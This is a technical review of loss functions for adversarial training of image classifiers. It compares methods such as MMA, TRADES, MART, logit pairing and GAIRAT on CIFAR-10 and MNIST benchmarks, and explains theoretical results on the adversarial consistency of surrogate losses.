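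$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\ d_{\max}-d(x_i)\big) + c\sum_{\text{wrong}}\text{CE}(x_j,y_j)$$

Correctly classified images contribute to the loss until their distance reaches the cap $d_{\max}$. For misclassified images, the first goal of training is to correct the prediction.

The distance depends on the network's parameters in a complicated way, but under smoothness conditions its gradient with respect to them is a multiple of the gradient of the margin loss at $x+\delta^*$, where $\delta^*$ is the smallest change that reaches the boundary. Lowering the loss at that point therefore pushes the boundary away. The training procedure approximates the point by running PGD and then searching along the line between the original and altered images for where the prediction flips.

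Ding and colleagues found training on the margin loss itself unstable, because its gradient jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. They instead used cross-entropy at the boundary point. They also added ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered images, because without it the loss became so flat around the images that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

This approach also exposes a weakness of training with a fixed budget. If an image is closer to the boundary than the budget, lowering the loss at the edge of the perturbation set may not move the boundary away from the image. Ding and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary for 500 training images after training with a Euclidean limit. With ordinary adversarial training, 37.8% were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% with MMA.

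The effect on robust accuracy was smaller. These are their CIFAR-10 results under 320 combined PGD attacks per image, with a limit on each pixel value:

| Training | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Ordinary, budget 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
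| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA kept most of its accuracy on clean inputs even with a cap of 32/255, whereas standard adversarial training lost 16 points when its budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255. This makes MMA useful to a developer who doesn't know the attacker's budget. At 8/255, however, MMA beat standard adversarial training by only 0.7 points and was 5.7 points behind TRADES.

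Ding and colleagues also found a simpler remedy for large budgets. Ordinary training with a budget of 24/255 failed, reaching only about 10% accuracy even without an attack. When they kept the same loss but raised the budget gradually from zero over 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the network reached 58.36% accuracy without an attack and 41.13% against attacks with a budget of 8/255.

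### Squared error and distances between features

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few images that the model gets confidently wrong can dominate an update. The squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label is bounded:

$$\sum_k \big(p_k(x')-\mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)^2$$

Squared error on the class probabilities never exceeds 2. With two classes and a probability of 0.01 for the true class, its slope with respect to the margin is about −0.04, while that of cross-entropy is −0.99. Training with squared error therefore pushes the network much less to fit images that it confidently misclassifies.

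In 2022, Pang and colleagues proposed training on squared error for a different reason. The usual robust error requires the same prediction throughout the perturbation set, which they considered too strict if the true class probabilities vary within it. They wanted to compare the model's probabilities at $x'$ with the true ones, which are unknown. A distance, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so they could use the known label at $x$ to bound the unknown error at $x'$.

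With squared error, the losses of right and wrong predictions still overlap. A wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.5, and a correct one among ten classes can have a squared error of up to 0.9. In leaderboard results, the WideResNet-70-16 by Pang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 63.35% under AutoAttack, and two networks of the same architecture that Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2021 have 64.25% and 66.58%. These networks were trained with different recipes, so the results don't show whether squared error helped or hurt robustness.

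The earlier *Rethinking SoftMax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang et al., 2020) defines a loss on a network's features, the values computed just before the logits. It fixes a centre $\mu_y$ for each class in advance and minimises $\tfrac12\lVert h(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2$, where $h(x)$ is the feature vector, to pack each class tightly around its centre. Pang and colleagues report much better robustness, even under attacks adapted to the defence, with little extra computation.

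### Logit pairing and a harder search

A new training loss can make the network harder to attack with standard settings and leave its adversarial examples in place. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty for differences between the logits of an original image and its altered version:

$$\text{CE}(x,y) + \lambda\,D\big(z(x),z(x')\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance. They reported that this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9% under a targeted attack with a budget of 16/255.

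Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the released network in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen target class 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published result came from other networks, which they had not released.

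Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing. It was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's loss, so PGD needed more steps. They also criticised the training objective for using cross-entropy on unaltered images, unlike the min-max problem. TRADES does the same and remained robust under strong attacks, so this alone can't explain the failure. A more relevant difference may be that TRADES searches for the altered image with the largest divergence and then reduces that same divergence. Kannan and colleagues trained against targeted attacks on cross-entropy, which may leave large logit differences elsewhere in the perturbation set.

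Kannan and colleagues also proposed two cheaper methods that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with both and attacked 1,000 MNIST images, using a budget of 0.3:

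| Training | 40 small PGD steps | 200 large PGD steps | The same, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Every attack in the table maximised the loss for the true label, so the decline came entirely from more thorough searching. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, changing the search settings reversed the ranking. Logit squeezing looked better than ordinary adversarial training under ten PGD steps (27.0% accuracy against 16.0%), but it was worse under 400 steps with 100 restarts (1.7% against 6.7%).

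A single run of a gradient-free attack would not have exposed the problem, since the MNIST network with logit squeezing still had 54.1% accuracy after it. The loss around the images had many local maxima, which also hinder gradient-free search.

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need little computation. When Mosbach and colleagues combined it with training on half original and half altered images, robust accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. When they added it to training on altered images only, robust accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST and from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. It may add some robustness, but far less than originally claimed.

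### Reweighting that misleads cross-entropy

GAIRAT keeps cross-entropy but gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Jingfeng Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the training attack counts the number of PGD steps $\kappa$, out of a maximum of $K$, during which the network still classifies an image correctly. The weight on that image's loss is

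$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

before rescaling within each batch. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies from the start gets a weight of almost 1. An image that survives five steps gets 0.5, and one that survives all ten gets 0.00005. The rationale is that networks have limited capacity and should spend it on images that an attacker can actually reach.

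Under 20-step PGD, the last checkpoint reached 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues repeated the attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, but multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy.

| Training | PGD with original logits | PGD with logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
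| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying the logits made the attack weaker on the ordinary network and much stronger on GAIRAT. If we use the lower accuracy for each network, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead to almost three points behind. Running PGD for 200 steps with the original logits had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so extra steps alone would not have shown that GAIRAT was behind.

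Larger logits usually shrink the gradient, though Hitaj and colleagues say that the scaling restores it. The scaling more likely strengthens the attack because GAIRAT's logits are too close together, so that unscaled cross-entropy spreads the attack over too many wrong classes. GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images that survive the training attack, so training does little to widen their margins.

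Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. They attribute this to training against only one attack. But GAIRAT is also weak against the scaled attack, which is still PGD on cross-entropy, so its weakness extends beyond unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### Gains from data and network size

Wang and colleagues also trained with extra unlabelled images, using labels assigned by another network. This allows a comparison of the effect of the loss with the effect of the data. The TRADES results with extra images come from RST, which applies the TRADES loss to labelled and unlabelled images. All figures are for 20-step PGD.

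| Extra images | Network | TRADES loss | MART loss | Gain from MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.40% | 58.56% | 2.16 |
| 100,000 | WideResNet-34-8 | 59.60% | 61.88% | 2.28 |
| 500,000 | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.10% | 65.04% | 1.94 |

Switching from TRADES to MART gained about two points each time. Adding 500,000 images gained 6.7 points with TRADES and 6.5 with MART, even though the network was shallower. The rows differ in more than the number of images, but the extra data mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

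UAT++, another method in the same comparison, uses the same divergence term as RST but computes the cross-entropy on altered images. With 500,000 extra images, its robust accuracy was almost the same as RST's, at 62.76%, but its accuracy without an attack was lower, at 86.21% compared with 89.70%. Computing the cross-entropy on original images, as TRADES does, may therefore improve accuracy without an attack more than it improves robustness.

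Network size also affects robust accuracy. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues published a WideResNet-28-10 with 63.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and a much larger WideResNet-70-16 with 66.11%.

The top of the RobustBench leaderboard also reflects scale more than new losses. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 by Zekai Wang and colleagues ranks fifth. Zekai Wang's group used the TRADES loss with millions of images from a generative model, and Bartoldson's group extended that approach with a larger network and more generated images. The ninth-place model, a smaller WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues, does use a newer loss, IKL, which modifies the divergence in TRADES. It ranks well for its size, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the result is due to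 the loss.

*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 category, all published between 2018 and 2024, so the leaderboard offers no evidence about losses from 2025 or 2026. Recent research still builds on older losses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, changes the network's activations and tests the change with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among similar add-ons with all three, so developers can improve robustness without changing the loss.

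### Training length and robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust if training goes on too long, a problem called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images typically peaks just after developers first reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and then declines. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust overfitting lowered the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training under 20-step PGD by 3.4 points, almost as much as the gain from switching to TRADES. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can therefore make the first method's loss look better than it is.

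Robey and colleagues argue that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate in the training attack. In their alternative, the attacker uses BETA, their class-by-class margin attack, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the resulting image. They compared this with ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18, using ten attack steps for both.

| Test attack | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, last | BETA training, best | BETA training, last |
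|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 46.74% | 39.90% | 45.67% | 45.39% |
| 40-step PGD | 45.91% | 39.45% | 45.22% | 45.00% |
| 10-step BETA | 43.64% | 40.21% | 44.54% | 44.36% |
| APGD | 44.36% | 42.62% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell by 6.8 points between the best and last checkpoints with ordinary training, and by 0.3 points with BETA training. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, so a developer who stops training at the right time gains little robustness from BETA. BETA's best checkpoint was more accurate without an attack, at 85.37% against 83.71%, but its training attack needs much more computation.

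The drop for ordinary training was smaller under BETA (3.4 points) and APGD (1.7 points), which are usually stronger attacks than PGD. But both were weaker than PGD on the last checkpoint, so the fairest comparison uses the lowest accuracy across the attacks for each checkpoint. By that measure, accuracy fell from 43.64% to 39.45% with ordinary training and from 44.32% to 44.12% with BETA training. Ordinary training does overfit, but less than the ten-step PGD result suggests and more than the APGD result suggests.

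Robust accuracy still dropped in at least one setting with BETA training. With 20 attack steps, it fell from 49.96% to 48.67% under ten-step PGD and from 46.91% to 45.90% under BETA.

### Is the surrogate to blame?

Robey and colleagues' experiments support their explanation. TRADES and MART also overfitted, losing 5.5 and 8.0 points under ten-step PGD. All the methods that lost this much used a cross-entropy or divergence attack in training, while BETA training, which used the margin loss, lost little.

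However, this explanation is incomplete. An overfitting network keeps improving on its training images while it gets worse on new ones. The mismatch between cross-entropy and errors affects both sets of images, so on its own it doesn't explain why performance on them should diverge. The mismatch also can't arise with two classes. If it were the only cause, two-class networks trained with a good enough attack should not suffer from robust overfitting, but Robey and colleagues did not test this.

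MART's results elsewhere also suggest that the surrogate is not the only cause. MART's training attack maximises cross-entropy, yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments MART lost only 1.2 points under 20-step PGD and almost nothing under the margin attack. They found that the divergence term reduced overfitting late in training. Robey and colleagues saw a large drop with MART, but they used a different network and schedule. Wang and colleagues trained for only 25 epochs after first lowering the learning rate, which may have been too few for the full decline to appear.

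Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that late in training the network resists the attack on most training images, and these easy images dominate the updates at the expense of the few it still gets wrong. They observed a sudden rise in the number of easy images when the learning rate fell, which fits the timing. The results for their remedy, GAIRAT, support this explanation less well. Under 20-step PGD, GAIRAT lost 4.1 points of accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, compared with 5.2 for ordinary adversarial training. Under a stronger PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts, both lost about 5.2 points. Since GAIRAT also makes cross-entropy attacks less reliable, even the smaller drop under 20-step PGD may be partly an artefact.

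BETA training replaces the attack loss, but it also runs nine searches per image and may use a different optimiser. To isolate the effect of the attack loss, researchers could train one network with a single PGD search on the margin loss and another with nine targeted searches that keep the image with the highest cross-entropy. If only the first network avoided robust overfitting, that would be good evidence that the attack loss was responsible.

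## When minimising the worst-case loss minimises the robust error

A loss function is adversarially consistent if driving its average worst-case value as low as possible also drives the robust error as low as possible, whatever the data distribution. This definition assumes unlimited data, an attack that always finds the highest loss in the perturbation set, and a model that can represent any function. Cross-entropy is not adversarially consistent, even with two classes.

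No useful loss always ranks two models correctly by robust error, but some losses guarantee that a model whose worst-case loss is close to the minimum also has close to the minimum robust error. The easy case is when the worst-case cross-entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero. The robust error is at most this loss divided by $\ln 2$, so it approaches zero too. The difficult case is when the classes overlap, or the attacker can make them overlap, so that even the best model has a substantial loss.

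### Consistency without an attacker

Let the two labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the logit for $+1$ minus the logit for $-1$. The margin is then $y f(x)$, and a surrogate loss is a function $\phi$ of the margin. If a share $\eta$ of the inputs at some point have the label $+1$ and the model gives that point a score of $\alpha$, the average loss there is

$$C(\eta,\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

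Without an attacker, the score at one input doesn't affect the loss at any other, so the best function has the best score at each input. With $\eta = 0.7$, the best score is 0.847 for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge loss. Both are positive, so the model predicts $+1$, the more frequent label.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that this works for a convex loss exactly when its slope at zero is negative. The slope of $C$ at $\alpha = 0$ is $(2\eta-1)\,\phi'(0)$. If $\eta$ is above one half and $\phi'(0)$ is negative, the average loss falls as the score rises from zero, and convexity rules out a lower value at negative scores. The best score therefore has the right sign. If $\eta$ is exactly one half, either prediction is wrong half the time, so the sign doesn't matter. The logistic loss, with slope $-1/2$ at zero, and the hinge loss, with slope $-1$, both meet the condition.

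Sometimes no function attains the lowest loss. For example, if every input has the label $+1$, the logistic loss keeps falling as the score grows. Consistency is therefore defined using sequences of functions. A loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions whose average loss approaches its infimum also has an error rate that approaches its infimum.

### Why the inputs no longer separate

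If an attacker can move an input by up to $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss at that input depends on the scores at every point within that distance. The perturbation sets of neighbouring inputs overlap, so one score can affect the loss at many inputs, and the learner can no longer choose each score independently.

Suppose half the data lies at 0 with the label $+1$, half lies at 1 with the label $-1$, and the budget is 0.6. A model can avoid errors on either input alone by giving the correct label throughout that input's perturbation set. But the attacker can move both inputs to 0.5, where the model has to give a single answer, so any model is wrong on at least half the data under attack.

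A proof that considers each input separately does not capture this conflict. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that the lowest possible loss at a single input is the same with or without an attacker, because the attacker cannot increase the loss when the score is constant over the perturbation set.

### The counterexample

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapted their example into a short proof. In their version, both classes are equally common and spread uniformly over the same ball of radius $R$. The budget is $2R$, so the attacker can move any input to any other point in the ball. In this section, a score of exactly zero counts as a prediction of $-1$, not as an automatic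 error.

The inputs contain no information about the labels, so no model can have an error rate below one half. A model that always gives the same answer reaches this limit, and an attacker can't increase its error. The lowest possible worst-case average logistic loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, and a model that gives every input a score of zero attains it.

For each $n$, let $f_n$ be the function that gives the centre of the ball a score of $1/n$ and every other point a score of $-1/n$. The attacker gives every input a margin of $-1/n$ by moving those labelled $+1$ away from the centre and those labelled $-1$ to the centre.

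| $n$ | Worst-case logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.744 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.698 | 100% |
| 1000 | 0.694 | 100% |
| Lowest possible | 0.693 | 50% |

Along the sequence, the loss approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at twice its minimum. The zero function, which the sequence approaches, has the lowest robust error, so checking only exact minimisers would not reveal the problem. Frank and Niles-Weed note that checking minimisers is enough when there is no attacker.

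The same failure occurs without the special point at the centre, for any classifier with bounded scores that answers $+1$ somewhere in the ball and $-1$ somewhere else. Its robust error is 100%, because the attacker can always reach a wrong answer. Dividing its scores by a large enough $n$ brings the worst-case loss as close to $\ln 2$ as we like without changing any of its decisions. This happens because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, while the error does not.

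The problem in this example is the loss that the defender minimises. A better attack objective would not help, because the attacker is already making the best possible moves.

The same construction works for cross-entropy with $K$ equally common classes, where the lowest worst-case loss is $\ln K$ and the lowest robust error is $1 - 1/K$. A model with nearly equal logits that prefers one class in part of the ball and another class elsewhere has a worst-case loss close to $\ln K$ and a robust error of 100%. With ten classes, this error is ten percentage points above the minimum, but the gap is again 50 points if only two of the ten classes occur in the data.

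### A complete test for a loss

Frank and Niles-Weed then proved exactly which losses are adversarially consistent. They assume that $\phi$ is continuous, never negative and never increasing, and that it approaches zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big) \;<\; \phi(0)$$

The left-hand side is the lowest average loss at a point where both labels are equally likely. A score of zero gives an average loss of $\phi(0)$, so the condition requires that some nonzero score, which favours one label, gives a lower average loss.

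| Loss | Formula | $\phi(0)$ | Lowest average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | 0.693 | 0.693, at $\alpha=0$ | no |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$ | 1 | 1, for $\alpha$ from −1 to 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ | 0.5 | 0.5, for every $\alpha$ | no |
| Ramp of width $\rho$ | $\min(1, \max(0, 1-\alpha/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5, for $\alpha \ge \rho$ or $\alpha \le -\rho$ | yes |
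| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5, in the limit of large $\alpha$ | yes |

Every convex loss fails, because the average of a convex function's values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is at least its value at $0$. Some non-convex losses, such as the ordinary sigmoid, also fail. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that shifting such losses to the right would make them consistent, but they could prove only a weaker property. The theorem confirms their conjecture.

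In the counterexample, every input has a negative margin after the attack, so the ramp loss is 1 for every $n$ in the bad sequence. A constant score of $\rho$ has a loss of 0 on one class and 1 on the other, which averages to one half, so the bad sequence does not approach the minimum loss.

The proof for general data goes through a version of the game in which the attacker moves first:

1. There is a best pair of attacked distributions, one for each class, that the attacker can choose before seeing the model. The lowest ordinary loss on these distributions equals the lowest worst-case loss on the original data.
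2. A sequence that minimises the worst-case loss must therefore come close to minimising the ordinary loss on the attacked data. The chosen attack must also come close to being the worst one for the functions in the sequence.
3. If the condition holds, a score near zero always costs a fixed amount more than the best score, whatever the value of $\eta$. The share of attacked inputs with scores near zero must therefore vanish.
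4. The 0-1 error jumps only at zero. With almost no scores near the jump, the attack that is nearly worst for the loss is also nearly worst for the error, and the robust error approaches its minimum.

Step 3 fails in the counterexample because all the scores gather around zero, where the prediction can change while the loss barely changes.

For the ramp loss there is a simpler proof that also gives a rate. The ramp is never below the 0-1 error, and its lowest worst-case average equals the lowest robust error. So

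$$\text{excess robust error} \;\le\; \text{excess worst-case ramp loss}$$

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. A model whose worst-case ramp loss is within 0.02 of the minimum has a robust error within two percentage points of the minimum.

Replacing cross-entropy with the ramp loss or the shifted sigmoid would provide this guarantee about the minimum, but might make the minimum much harder to reach in training. The ramp loss is flat for negative margins, so an input that the model misclassifies under attack contributes no gradient, just as with the 0-1 error. The shifted sigmoid has a nonzero slope everywhere, but at a margin of −5 the slope is only about −0.002, compared with −0.993 for the logistic loss.

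### How unusual the failure is

The counterexample needs two identical classes and a budget as large as the whole data set, conditions far from those of photographs. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, identified when convex losses fail for data with a density, meaning that no single point or thin surface carries any probability. For such data, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one if and only if the best robust classifier is unique in a particular sense.

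Each classifier can be described by the region where it predicts $+1$. Two best robust classifiers are equivalent if every region that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also a best robust classifier. Equivalent classifiers can therefore differ only where the difference doesn't affect the robust error. In the counterexample, "always $+1$" and "always $-1$" are both best, with a robust error of 50%. A classifier that predicts $+1$ on half the ball lies between them but has a robust error of 100%, so the two are not equivalent, and the best robust classifier is not unique up to equivalence.

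A less artificial example has two equally common classes, normally distributed in one dimension with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attacker, the best rule is to predict $+1$ above zero and $-1$ below, and it is wrong 15.9% of the time. With a budget of 0.5 it is still the best rule, and its robust error is 30.9%. At a budget of 1 its robust error reaches 50%, the same as for a constant answer, and at 1.5 it is 69.1%, so both constant answers are better. Frank reports that the best robust classifier is unique exactly when the budget is below half the distance between the means, which is 1 here. Logistic and hinge loss are consistent for this data only when the budget is below 1.

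If the two bell curves instead have the same mean but different widths, the best robust classifier is unique for every budget. However far the attacker can move an input, almost every input far enough from the mean belongs to the wider class, so a constant answer is never best.

The optimal attack explains the difference. Frank proves that, for data with a density, uniqueness holds exactly when the best attack places zero share of inputs at points where the two labels are equally likely. For the two equally wide bell curves, the best attack moves each class towards the other by the full budget. Once the budget reaches half the distance between the means, the attacker can make the classes coincide, so both labels are equally likely at every attacked input. As in the counterexample, a convex loss is then lowest when the scores for these inputs are zero, and functions with scores near zero can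 still have badly placed signs.

With a convex loss, minimising the worst-case loss still minimises the robust error if some model has a robust error of zero, for instance when the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Meunier and colleagues proved this for any loss that is consistent without an attacker. Perturbation budgets for photographs are meant to be too small to change the true label, so the classes may well be this far apart. But trained networks are far from a robust error of zero. Even the strongest CIFAR-10 networks misclassify more than a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack, so a theorem about the limit as the worst-case loss approaches its minimum has little bearing on them.

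Convex losses can fail even for small budgets. Frank cites a distribution where the best ordinary classifier is unique but the best robust classifier is not, for any budget above zero. It is not known whether well-behaved data always gives a unique robust classifier when the budget is small enough, and there is no general method for checking in more than one dimension.

### How fast the error falls

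Consistency does not determine how quickly the error falls as the loss approaches its minimum. A consistent loss might have to come within a millionth of its minimum before the error improves noticeably. Without an attacker, if the excess logistic loss is $t$, the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2t}$, so an excess loss of 0.005 allows an excess error of up to 10 percentage points. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most $t$, or half a percentage point in this example.

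In the bounds from 2025, Frank extends this kind of result to attacked data. The simplest version assumes that under some optimal attack, the share of $+1$ labels at an attacked point is never within $a$ of one half. Statisticians call this Massart's noise condition. If $C^*(\eta)$ is the lowest value of $C(\eta,\alpha)$ over all scores $\alpha$, then

$$\text{excess robust error} \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*(\tfrac12-a)}\cdot\text{excess worst-case loss}$$

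The first factor is about 2.62. For adversarially consistent losses, the bound holds with $a = 0$, so it applies to all data. The total factor is then about 11.3 for the sigmoid shifted by 1 and 5.2 for the ramp. The direct proof for the ramp gave a factor of 1, so the general bound is probably loose.

For a convex loss, the factor depends on $a$, which measures how far the probability of a $+1$ label stays from 50% under attack. In Frank's example, the inputs are spread over two intervals with a gap of $2\delta$ between them. In one interval 75% of the labels are $+1$, and in the other 25% are. If the budget is at most $\delta$, the attacker gains nothing by moving any input, and $a$ is 0.25. For the logistic loss this gives a factor of about 20, so a worst-case loss within 0.001 of its minimum puts the robust error within two percentage points of its minimum. With $a = 0.05$ the factor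 is over 500, and it grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero.

The two equally wide bell curves have no such gap, because the label frequencies pass continuously through one half. Frank gives a weaker bound for data like this, which depends on how much of the attacked data has label frequencies close to one half. The bound gets worse as the budget approaches half the distance between the means and fails when the budget reaches that value. Nobody has shown that any of these bounds is the best possible.

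Another way to repair a convex loss is to move the threshold, the score at which the prediction changes. Frank notes that Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses in 2023, assuming the developer can choose the threshold after training instead of fixing it at zero. In the counterexample, any threshold outside the range from $-1/n$ to $1/n$ turns $f_n$ into a constant classifier with the lowest possible robust error. Moving the threshold would be easy to try on a real two-class model, but choosing it well requires a reliable estimate of robust error at each candidate value.

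### A corrected claim about calibration

Before these results, researchers studied a simpler property called calibration, which is the same guarantee as consistency but for one input at a time. Without an attacker, and when any function can be chosen, a continuous loss is calibrated exactly when it is consistent. With an attacker, calibration is still necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient, because perturbation sets overlap.

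Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied linear models whose weights have a Euclidean length of 1. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of $\gamma$ can lower the margin of such a model by at most $\gamma$, so an input is robust if its margin exceeds $\gamma$. The robust error is therefore the ordinary 0-1 error with the margin threshold moved from 0 to $\gamma$. They showed that no convex loss is calibrated for this problem, identified non-convex losses that are, and stated that calibration implies consistency.

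Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved that the last statement is false. In one of their tests, the inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the budget is 0.707. Labels are fixed on three quarters of the circle, and 25% of the labels on the remaining quarter are flipped. The best linear model points at an angle of 45 degrees and has a robust error of 50.0%. Minimising the hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses all gave an angle of about 8 degrees, with a robust error of about 52.6% for the three losses whose figures are available. The results were almost the same for the ramp and sigmoid losses, which were calibrated in this test, as for the hinge and logistic losses, which were not.

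Their general theorem is the stronger result that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss that depends only on the margin is consistent for these linear models, even if the loss is replaced by its worst case over the perturbation set.

In a corrigendum, Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim that calibration always implies consistency. Their definition of calibration was also wrong, because it took the lowest loss over all inputs instead of the lowest loss for each input. Their main results still held with small changes. They added that convex losses can be calibrated under Massart's noise condition, which agrees with Frank's later bounds.

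A second disagreement was about how to treat a model that outputs a score of exactly zero. Awasthi and colleagues count this as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that the zero function is then always wrong, even on a single point with evenly split labels and no attacker. The zero function minimises every convex loss there, so no convex loss would be consistent even in ordinary classification, which contradicts the 2006 theorem. They therefore assign a score of zero to one of the two classes. Convex losses are still inconsistent under that rule when there is an attacker, so the negative result does not depend on the convention.

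### Guarantees for a limited set of models

The ramp loss is adversarially consistent when the learner can choose any function, as Frank and Niles-Weed allow. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues seems to contradict this result, but it allows only linear models of a fixed size. A restricted learner may have to accept more errors in one region to reduce errors in another, and minimising the loss can lead to a different choice from minimising the 0-1 error.

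When the set of models is restricted, minimising the worst-case loss can fail to minimise the robust error, even if a robust error of zero is attainable. In another test by Awasthi and colleagues, the two classes lay on separate line segments, and one linear model was robust on every input at a budget of 0.1. Minimising the four losses from the circle test gave models with robust errors between 7.0% and 7.8%. Part of the reason is that a linear model of fixed size can't increase its scores, so a logistic loss can't approach zero however well the classes separate. A ramp loss with a suitable width could reach zero within this set of models, and minimising it gave a robust error of zero.

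Their positive theorems generalise this case. They require the set of models to contain one with zero robust error and one with the lowest loss any function could reach. Under these conditions, minimising the surrogate involves no trade-offs, and the ramp loss is consistent for several kinds of model, including neural networks with one hidden layer and no limit on the output weights.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, take a different approach with what they call $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds, where $\mathcal H$ is the set of models under consideration. Such a bound compares a model with the best one in $\mathcal H$, instead of the best function of any kind, and it applies to every model in the set, not only in the limit. They first prove bounds without an attacker for a family of losses they call comp-sum losses:

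$$\ell_\tau = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\tau}\Big(p_y^{\,\tau-1}-1\Big) & \tau\neq 1\\[2mm] -\ln p_y & \tau = 1\end{cases}$$

Here $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the true class. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives cross-entropy, and $\tau = 2$ gives $1-p_y$, the mean absolute error. If a correction term is zero and the excess loss is $t$, the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2t}$ for cross-entropy and at most $Kt$ for the mean absolute error, where $K$ is the number of classes.

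| Excess loss | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error, 10 classes | Mean absolute error, 1000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10% | 5% | no useful limit |
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 10% |

The linear bound for the mean absolute error eventually becomes the tighter one, but with many classes this happens only when the model's loss is extremely close to its minimum.

The correction term, the minimizability gap, is the lowest average loss that a single model in $\mathcal H$ can reach, minus the average loss from choosing the best model in $\mathcal H$ separately for each input. The gap is zero if $\mathcal H$ contains every function, but usually not if $\mathcal H$ is restricted. If the gap is large, the bound allows a large excess error even for a model with the lowest loss in $\mathcal H$.

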